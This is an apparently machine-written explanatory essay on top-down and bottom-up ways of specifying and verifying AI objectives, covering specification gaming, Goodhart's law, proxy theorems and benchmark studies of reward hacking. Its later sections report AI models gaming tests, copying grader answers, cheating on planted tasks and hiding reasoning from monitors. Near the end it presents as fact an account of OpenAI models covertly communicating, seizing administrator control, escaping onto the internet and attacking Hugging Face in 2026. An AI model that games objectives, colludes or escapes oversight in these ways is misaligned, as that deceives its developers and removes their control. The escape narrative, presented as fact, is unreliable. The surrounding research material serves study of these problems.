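# Top-down and bottom-up approaches to specifying and verifying AI objectives

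## What the two approaches are

Top-down and bottom-up are two ways to specify what an AI system should do and verify that it does it. In the top-down approach, designers write one statement of what the whole system must achieve and derive the goals and design of every part from it. In the bottom-up approach, they specify small parts, check each one separately, and combine the checked parts into a whole. Engineers were already debating the two approaches for ordinary software in the 1960s. The debate matters for AI because people now give AI systems goals that are hard to put into words, and a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they meant.

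### Objectives, specifications and verification

An objective is the goal that designers give a system, in a form the system can act on. In much of modern AI, that form is a number. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by trial and error. Designers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training shifts the system towards actions that score higher.

A specification is any statement, formal or informal, of what a system must or must not do. Reward functions, traffic rules and sentences in design documents are all examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review from the AI company DeepMind, counts even the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task.

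Specifications differ in how much of the system they cover. In a smart home, for example, a computer controls the lights, locks and alarms. "If there is a fire, everyone gets out" is a global specification because it concerns the result of the whole system, and nobody can check it by looking at the lights alone. "The lights come on within a second of the command" is a local specification, which an engineer can check by testing the lights by themselves.

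Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for it. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what the designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent learning to stack Lego blocks. Its designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

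The learning algorithm worked well here, but the reward was incomplete. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Neither condition is hard to write down once somebody has thought of it.

Verification means establishing, by proof or by test, that a system meets its specification. Testing examines some of the things a system might do, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them within a model of the system. In model checking, for instance, a program takes a description of every possible run and checks whether each one satisfies a logical property. Testing takes less work, but its value as evidence depends on how the test conditions relate to real ones. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) argues that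 even billions of accident-free miles in a simulator are inconclusive evidence of safety unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real miles.

Verifying that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is the right one. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example from their earlier work. They tested a governor, a component that chooses among the tasks a robot's planner suggests, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the code of ethics (keep humans from harm, obey them, protect yourself, in that order of priority). The researchers had a model checker run the governor on every possible combination of rankings for two or three candidate tasks. Whenever the governor picked a task that broke the third law, all the alternatives broke the first or the second, so the program followed the laws. Dennis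 and Fisher say explicitly that their proof did not settle whether those laws match what the people affected would want.

### The two procedures

A top-down designer writes the global specification first. For the smart home, it might be the sentence about the fire. The designer then works out what this requires: something to detect the fire, something to warn the people, and something to light their way. Each requirement becomes the specification of a part, and the designer breaks down each part in the same way until the pieces are simple enough to build directly. At every level, the designer checks whether the parts would together meet the requirements of the level above if each did its job. The designer can therefore examine the whole system from the start, but only on paper, and doesn't have a working version until late in the process.

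In machine learning, developers often don't specify the intermediate goals. They write one reward for the final result, and training finds whatever internal arrangement earns it. This is still top-down, since everything derives from a single global objective, but nobody has had a chance to read the intermediate goals, so checking is mostly limited to the finished system's behaviour.

A bottom-up designer first writes a local specification for each part, such as the smoke detector, the lamp controller and the door lock. Engineers build each part and check it against its own specification. They then have to derive the behaviour of the whole system. Sometimes they can prove it from the local specifications, for example when each part has a contract (a statement of what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return). Otherwise, they first see how the whole system behaves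 when they assemble the parts.

Examining one part of a system at a time is attractive partly because it leaves fewer states to check. If a system has ten parts with ten possible states each, engineers have a hundred states to check part by part, but the parts can combine in ten billion ways.

### The bet behind each approach

Brian Randell of IBM described top-down and bottom-up design in a working paper for the 1968 NATO Software Engineering Conference. In his account, a top-down designer starts at the outer limits of the proposed system and works downwards, deciding what a component should do before working out how it could do it. A bottom-up designer combines building blocks into steadily more complex arrangements. The top-down designer trusts that someone can build the components the design calls for, whereas the bottom-up designer starts with a component that can certainly be built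 but has to guess whether it will be useful.

Randell thought it foolish to follow either approach blindly, but the failure he saw "all too frequently" came from working bottom-up. Designers did this, perhaps without realising, and were then surprised when components they had optimised individually formed a poor system. He saw the top-down philosophy mainly as an attempt to correct this imbalance. He also thought nobody practised it purely, because a designer who specifies a component before designing it can hardly avoid drawing on experience of what is feasible.

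For AI, the relevant experience may not exist. *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, a LessWrong forum post, compares AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) to building a bridge across a river. Mathematics and computer science, which engineers understand, are on the near bank. Desire, empathy and respect are on the far bank. They look like useful building blocks from a distance, but nobody knows how they work inside. A design that includes a box labelled "human values" is an extreme form of the top-down bet.

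One commenter raised the opposite risk, that researchers work on a component without knowing how useful it is. Many researchers study adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model although a person would read them correctly. The commenter thought this work valuable, but wanted someone to ask whether a solution would make it possible to build a safe AI, and if so how. Another participant objected that software was a poor comparison and that alignment was closer to fundamental science, where understanding comes a step at a time. The objection has some force against detailed early designs, but less against the commenter's question, which a scientist choosing what to work on could also ask.

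### Mixtures

In the 1970s the top-down approach became a standard method of programming, called stepwise refinement. Niklaus Wirth's paper *Program development by stepwise refinement* treats programming as a sequence of design decisions that split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. But structured programming, the fuller method that developed around stepwise refinement, worked both top-down and bottom-up. Floyd (1979) explained this in *The Paradigms of Programming* with the example of a program for solving simultaneous equations.

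The programmer first splits the job into two stages. The first rewrites the equations so that the last contains one unknown, the one above it two, and so on. The second solves the last equation and substitutes backwards. The programmer keeps splitting these stages until every step is easy, then works upwards from the machine. If the coefficients are ratios of polynomials, the hardware has no instructions for adding or multiplying them. The programmer therefore builds arithmetic for very long numbers, uses it to build arithmetic for polynomials, and continues until the tools can carry out the steps that need them.

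Most real systems are mixtures of this sort. Stanley Gill told the NATO conference that in practice "design proceeds from top and bottom, to meet somewhere in between", and that the meeting point varies with circumstances. A. G. Fraser of Cambridge could not tell which approach his own small projects had followed. He compared them to analysing the stresses in a welded frame, where an engineer fixes every joint except one, sees what happens to the free joint, then fixes it and frees another. Alan Perlis replied that this works very well with three or four people but goes out of control with a hundred. An AI agent today can easily be a mixture too, if developers trained its model on overall results and engineers tested the access controls in its surrounding software piece by piece.

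### The same words in machine ethics

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" in a different sense. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) calls a system top-down if its control architecture comes from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, and bottom-up if it acquires its moral behaviour through learning, development or simulated evolution. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* sorts the research in the same way and adds a class of hybrids. Dennis and Fisher describe a hybrid in which the machine learns how good or bad various outcomes are and then feeds those values into a theory that its programmers wrote.

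In machine ethics, "top-down" means that people write the norms, and "bottom-up" means that the machine learns them. In engineering, the terms describe whether work starts from the whole or from its parts, and questions about specifying and verifying objectives depend on this second sense. A system can be top-down in one sense and bottom-up in the other. The Lego agent was top-down in the engineering sense because it had a single objective for its whole task, but a machine ethicist would class it as bottom-up because it learned its behaviour from experience. A hand-written rule like "obey posted speed limits" inside one component that engineers test alone is top-down in the machine-ethics sense and bottom-up in the engineering sense. Wallach uses both senses in one article, remarking that engineers typically combine top-down analysis with bottom-up assembly of components.

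Dennis and Fisher note that explicit, hand-written principles are generally easier to verify, because decades of work on proving programs correct apply to them. Formal proof may not be possible for behaviour that a machine has learned from data, which leaves testing.

### Three failures to test them against

Specification gaming is the obvious test for both approaches. An approach does well if it narrows the gap between the letter of an objective and its intent, and keeps it narrow as systems improve, since a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Local rewards can be gamed, as a single overall objective can. Krakovna and colleagues give an example from a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, and to help it learn they added small rewards for hitting green blocks along the course.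 The agent instead went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

Badly designed incentives become a danger once a system contains several agents, human or artificial, with goals of their own. The rules that turn their choices into a joint outcome, which economists call a mechanism, may reward each agent for something that harms the whole. Randell described a case at the 1968 conference. Most people there agreed on the benefits of high-level programming languages, yet very few large projects used them. Randell explained that project managers optimised speed and memory use, which were easy to measure and which they expected their superiors to judge them on. They ignored portability and ease of rewriting, which might matter far more in the long run. Each manager was choosing sensibly given how the organisation measured performance, but Randell thought that people higher up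 would have chosen very differently.

Some bad outcomes occur simply because nobody foresaw them, without any loophole or conflict of interest. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) trace part of the problem to modular design. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute components to a machine, and there may be no person or group that fully understands how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. But small systems written from explicit principles can also fail this way, as Dennis and Fisher found with a smart home that would not evacuate.

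The house had an ethical reasoner based on the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an action with good and bad effects is permissible only if the agent intends no bad effect, the good outweighs the bad, and no bad effect is the means to the good one. The model assigned +10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, turning on the lights and evacuating had a total value of +9, so the good clearly outweighed the bad. But people needed the lights on to see their way out. This made a bad effect, the lights being on, the means to a good one, so the reasoner ruled the evacuation impermissible.

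The reasoner had applied its rules exactly as written. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could have read the model and approved it without noticing the problem, so having those affected sign off on a specification is too weak a safeguard. The developers could not at first agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which removes it from the causal chain that leads to the door. They also tried to verify directly the global property that the house always chooses to evacuate when there is a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening.

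## What goes wrong when one objective governs the whole system

The evacuation rule covers only one result of the smart home. Writing one objective for a whole system to maximise is harder, because that objective has to include everything that matters. If it leaves something out, the system gains nothing by preserving that thing and can often raise its score by using it up. The damage depends on how the omitted goods trade off against the measured ones and on how hard the system optimises.

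### An objective with something missing

Suppose an AI system divides ten hours of staff time a day at a small clinic between treating patients (x1 hours) and cleaning the wards (x2 hours). The true value of a day is ln(x1) + ln(x2), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before, and a day with almost no cleaning is terrible however many patients the staff see. Treatment hours are easy to count, so the managers tell the system to maximise x1 and don't mention cleaning.

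| Treatment hours (the proxy) | Cleaning hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the clinic starts with one hour of treatment, moving to five hours raises both the proxy score and the true value. Beyond five hours, every increase in the score lowers the true value, slowly at first and then without limit as cleaning time approaches zero. Managers who had seen only the early improvement would have had no reason to suspect that the objective was flawed.

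The collapse occurs only if time is limited, so that more treatment means less cleaning, and if the true value falls without bound as cleaning runs out. If the true value were x1 + x2, every split would be worth ten and the omission would be harmless. With square roots in place of logarithms, the loss would be limited, with the true value falling from 4.47 at the even split to 3.16 with no cleaning.

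*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the objective mentions only some of the attributes. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarises the setting as one of decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, meaning that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

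Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, questioned how far the result applied to real systems and found its conditions hard to understand. For example, an omitted good has some protection when the measured good depends on it. In a real clinic, dirty wards might make the staff ill and reduce the hours available for treatment, so the score would fall before cleaning reached zero.

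### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse and colleagues dropped the assumptions about trade-offs and asked when optimising a proxy could reduce the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy (the rule for choosing actions) raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable if no such change exists.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room.

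A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can be just as risky as one that ignores some of the rooms. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room. This is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, its expected proxy score and expected true value are both 0.5. The switch therefore raises the proxy score but halves the true value.

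Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The result holds because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and randomising lets the agent shift those frequencies by small amounts in many directions. If the proxy and the true reward weight them differently, some shift will raise one sum and lower the other. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

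This result covers far more environments than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but it establishes much less about the damage. A proxy counts as hackable if a single change in behaviour could score better on the proxy but worse on the true objective, even if the harm is tiny and training would never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe in practice, for example under limited optimisation.

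### How bad the divergence gets

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort the possible outcomes by severity. They treat the proxy, which is the measure being optimised, as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy. They represent optimisation by looking only at cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold to see what happens to the true goal.

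In the "no Goodhart" case, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy gradually stops being correlated with the goal among the highest scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum. In the strong case, pushing the proxy up drives the goal down to its minimum.

The benign case occurs when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. If the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the expected goal value rises by about 0.8 for each one-point rise in the threshold. Small differences in score among the top scorers would tell a designer little, but all the options would still be excellent. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the goal still rises when it is correlated with the discrepancy, although the correlation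 changes how fast.

In their strong case, the goal seldom takes extreme values, the discrepancy takes them much more often, and large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal's value is small. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy. In one version of their formula, the expected value of the goal when the score exceeds a threshold is roughly 1 divided by the square of that threshold. The goal's ordinary average is 1, but it falls to about 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0001 at a threshold of 100.

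Earlier analyses assumed that the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal was independent of the goal. Under that assumption, more frequent extreme discrepancies made matters worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where the discrepancy depends on the goal, the goal instead collapses faster when extremes are rarer. A designer therefore needs to know how a proxy's errors relate to the goal, as well as how large they can get. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings people can observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy directly.

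*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The claim about the breaking point has better support than the claim about the default. The bell-curve result shows that some imperfect proxies remain useful however hard they are optimised, and nobody has measured which kind of discrepancy real objectives have.

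### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer settles on a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment responds to every policy and picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

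They define a catastrophe by comparing the agent's results with two baselines, each based on a different kind of ignorance. The first, the contemporary value, is the best expected result from a policy chosen in total ignorance. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained, randomly initialised neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the primordial value, is the best expected result from maximising an uninformed reward. A superintelligent robot maximising a randomly generated reward function would be much worse than the untrained one, since it would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They therefore take the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

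A catastrophe is performance below a threshold between these two values. The term therefore covers any outcome sufficiently worse than leaving the agent idle, not only the end of humanity.

The main theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how many bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer conveys the objective in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least that many bits. To keep performance above the threshold, Marklund and colleagues show, the proxy must satisfy

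I ≥ D / a

Here I is the mutual information and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the safety threshold with a value slightly above the primordial value, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

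A simplified case shows why it matters which outcomes are attainable. Suppose outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The designer doesn't know which one, but the agent will find out and then choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Putting one safe outcome at the top of the overall ranking achieves little, because that outcome is probably unreachable. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the 1,000 groups, which multiplies the information required by about 1,000. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan.

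The bound can be large or modest depending on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could supply that much data, so the bound alone would not be an obstacle.

Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that one such outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But singling out some safe outcome can take far less information than describing a particular one in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough. The terabyte figure holds only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, which the theorem assumes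 but does not prove.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns about one learns nothing about another. People's preferences have much more structure. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, where the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable, the multiplier stays as large as before. More realistic kinds of generalisation, which they leave to later work, could shrink the bound considerably.

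Their most practical result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. The agent starts from a harmless spread of policies chosen in ignorance, then trades off expected proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from it. A parameter sets the optimisation pressure. Near zero, the agent hardly moves, and at high values the agent approaches a full maximiser.

Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy under some positive amount of pressure will beat the contemporary value. The proof assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that some starting policies turn out better than others. Similarly, clinic staff who start at one hour of treatment and stop at five gain from a proxy that would ruin them if they kept going.

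The theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a useful stopping point, or provide a way to find one. Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its state before reinforcement learning, and by stopping training early. But both methods hold the agent close to its starting point, so it can't achieve everything a stronger one could.

### Whether real systems meet the assumptions

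The theorem doesn't apply to objectives that score actions directly, the usual example being training a system to imitate people. But an imitation objective can't reward a system for discovering a cure for cancer that no human knows how to find, so developers are drawn to objectives that score outcomes. Much of today's training scores outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The assumption of a near-perfect optimiser is harder to accept. Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that their results cover any objective from a modern industrial pipeline, but they acknowledge that developers often train with early stopping and deploy the model with frozen parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything once deployed, though it may behave as if it were, and they call the safety of frozen models an open question. The deployed system can therefore fail to meet the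 theorem's conditions even when the objective meets them.

Maier and colleagues explain why a trained model never satisfies its objective exactly. The model can represent only some of the possible functions, it learns from a limited sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops before finding the best solution. In one of their examples, a vision model learned to associate insects with foliage and then failed on insects against unusual backgrounds, an error that would have occurred even with a perfectly written objective.

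These imperfections weaken the argument that catastrophe is inevitable, but they don't make a model safe. A model can fall short of maximising its score and still find a loophole, as the agent that flipped over the Lego block did. Experiments can show how often this happens.

### How often models game their objectives

METR, which independently tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model gamed 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR table comparing rates of gaming under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when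 the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

To study what causes specification gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight environments where a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a salesperson model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, the file describing one of a data-entry model's tasks was empty, but an automatic check would accept any answer in the right format. Coding tasks included a test that required a wrong output, so only an incorrect program could pass every test.

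All the frontier models the researchers tested gamed most of the environments at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest. To examine the effect of training, they compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning for reasoning.

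The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of the earlier model's rate. Averaged over models, the increase was 43% in the non-coding environments and 301% in the coding ones. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to reach the loophole. Raising reasoning effort had a smaller effect. Every model gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of the six comparisons.

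In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with tools, where an honest solution was always available. One task asked an agent to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps. o3 instead copied the answers from a folder of metadata meant for the grader, taking only two steps. Overall rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how often current models do this.

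Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but got most of its later training from examples instead of reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. But the difference is in the same direction as in the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.

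Models seem to take shortcuts more often as the honest work gets harder, so a clean record on ordinary tasks gives limited assurance. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate of shortcut-taking rose from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but the rate fell for none of the 13 models, and the combined result was highly significant.

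The agents of late 2026 cheat at far higher rates in tests designed to tempt them. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work. Most environments combine a difficult assignment, a setting in which anyone would expect honest work, and a planted clue leading to a forbidden answer. For example, an agent in a competition has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to open the file, but not if it only notices the clue. The sycophancy category instead measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views.

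The overall scores ran from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Results also varied widely between categories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% in software engineering but 100% in tedious computation, where agents had to solve problems such as factoring a number without writing code. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not read a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

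These percentages measure responses to planted temptations, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. They also depend on the surrounding software. Excluding sycophancy, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with Meta's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planned.

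Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied opportunities to cheat that nobody had planted. They audited 3,810 runs in which agents had received full marks on existing benchmarks, and used language models to identify passes that the agent had not earned. A pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence of a specific exploit, the agent's intent, and a connection to the grade. The most common exploit was finding the official solution in the version history of the code the agent was supposed to repair.

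On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the declines to better alignment because they did not standardize the models' access to version history and the internet.

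The newer models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the change in Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. CheatBench's software category gives similar figures for the newest models, 10% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But their overall CheatBench scores were 46% and 47%, so their better behavior in software repair did not extend to the other kinds of work.

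Rogero describes the evidence on whether gaming rises with capability as mixed. Two studies found more gaming in more capable models, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found less. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer agents on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues. Rogero sees a clearer trend in how sophisticated the gaming is, from simple exploits to elaborate plans with many steps.

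### Learning the objective from feedback

Designers needn't write the objective themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward. This helps with qualities that are easier to recognise than to define. But the learned reward is still a proxy, and the theorem of Marklund and colleagues applies to it if training fixes it in advance.

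Learned rewards also have flaws. Phan and colleagues note that people's ratings can favour agreeable answers over truthful ones, so a model trained on them learns to flatter. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI, which had built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of those outputs to train further models. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins far too often.

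Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise. Designers can also keep updating the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed can lead to better results than setting it once. At the clinic, a manager who noticed the dirty wards at nine hours of treatment could add cleaning to the objective before much harm was done. This works if people can see and reverse the damage, and if the system's changes are slow enough for them to react. Marklund and colleagues hope that continual updating will avert catastrophe, but leave the conditions for success to future research.

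### Keeping the objective uncertain

An agent can also treat its stated objective as evidence about what people want, and remain unsure about the rest. Suppose the clinic's system assigns a 10% probability that cleaning matters as much as treatment, and a 90% probability that only treatment matters. To maximise expected value, it would spend about 9.1 hours on treatment and 0.9 on cleaning. The true value would be 2.11, well below the ideal 3.22 but far from a collapse. If the system lowered the 10% probability to 1%, the true value would fall to about −0.02, and at zero it would spend no time on cleaning.

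Uncertainty therefore protects only the goods that the system treats as possibly valuable, not those that nobody thought to include among the possibilities. If the agent averages over its uncertainty once and then maximises the result, the bound proved by Marklund and colleagues still applies. Their proof begins with this case, in which the proxy equals the expected true reward given all the information the proxy conveys. The theorem no longer applies only if the agent keeps learning, for instance by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of before it acts.

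### Patching the environment and the instructions

Developers can remove loopholes without changing the objective, and Thaman's results support this approach. He hardened the test environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, varying intermediate outputs and checking each step. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful solutions hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). None of the measures was technically difficult, though Thaman says that public benchmarks rarely use them. He expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

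Blocking one exploit can leave another available. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked access to a solution in a project's version history. The original exploit no longer worked, but a readable copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, no agent reached the material in the next round. They recommend testing every repair with new attempts as well as replaying the old exploit. Their evidence comes from only three repaired tasks.

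Instructions also help, but less reliably. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each environment, which nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task but had less effect on the coding tasks. They point out that in ordinary use, developers wouldn't know every exploit to forbid. Phan and colleagues found that general reminders to work honestly could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

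Penalising the behaviour during training risks teaching models to hide it. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors can search that text for signs of gaming. Building the monitor into the reward makes it part of the proxy, and Rogero reports that models can then learn to hide their reasoning and carry on gaming. Rewarding each step of the work, or dividing the goal among several agents, creates further measures that a system might game.

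A capable agent may also respond to a patch by looking for a way round it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months during training exploiting an internal software management system. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026 after a system crash. It revoked the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests OpenAI had set them.

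## Dividing a global goal among the parts

Even when a global specification captures everything its designers want, they can still make mistakes in dividing it into goals for the parts. In the smart home, the smoke detector, the alarm and the lights could all meet their specifications during a fire while the front door stayed locked, because nobody had mentioned fires in the lock's specification.

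### When a division is sound

Wiltsche (2018), in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, gives a formal condition for a sound division. Call the global specification φ and the local ones φ1 to φn. The division is sound if the following holds for every possible set of parts M1 to Mn:

if M1 meets φ1, M2 meets φ2, and so on up to Mn, then M1 to Mn running together meet φ

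The parts also have to fit the system's architecture, which determines the signals each part can read and the ones it can set. No two parts may set the same signal.

Suppose a global specification requires two robots to keep visiting all ten rooms of a building. A designer could assign rooms 1 to 5 to one robot and rooms 6 to 10 to the other. This division is sound because any two robots that meet their local specifications will also meet the global one. The designer could instead tell each robot to choose at least five rooms and keep visiting them. This division is unsound, even if it worked in every test, because both robots could choose the same five rooms and never visit the rest. Teams of language models can fail in a similar way when they divide a task and drop a constraint that applies to the whole.

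The condition doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the parts. If the designer told one robot to visit all ten rooms every second, no robot could comply. The condition would then hold trivially, because there would be no set of compliant parts to test it on. Designers therefore have to check separately that each local specification is achievable.

In large engineering projects, requirements pass down through several levels of suppliers. Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019) proved in *Correct-by-construction* that suppliers can work independently if two conditions hold at every level. The sub-requirements must together be at least as strict as the requirement above them, and each part must accept every value that the part before it may output. If a speed sensor may report anything up to 250 km/h but the controller accepts only readings up to 200, the two are incompatible, however well each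 one works.

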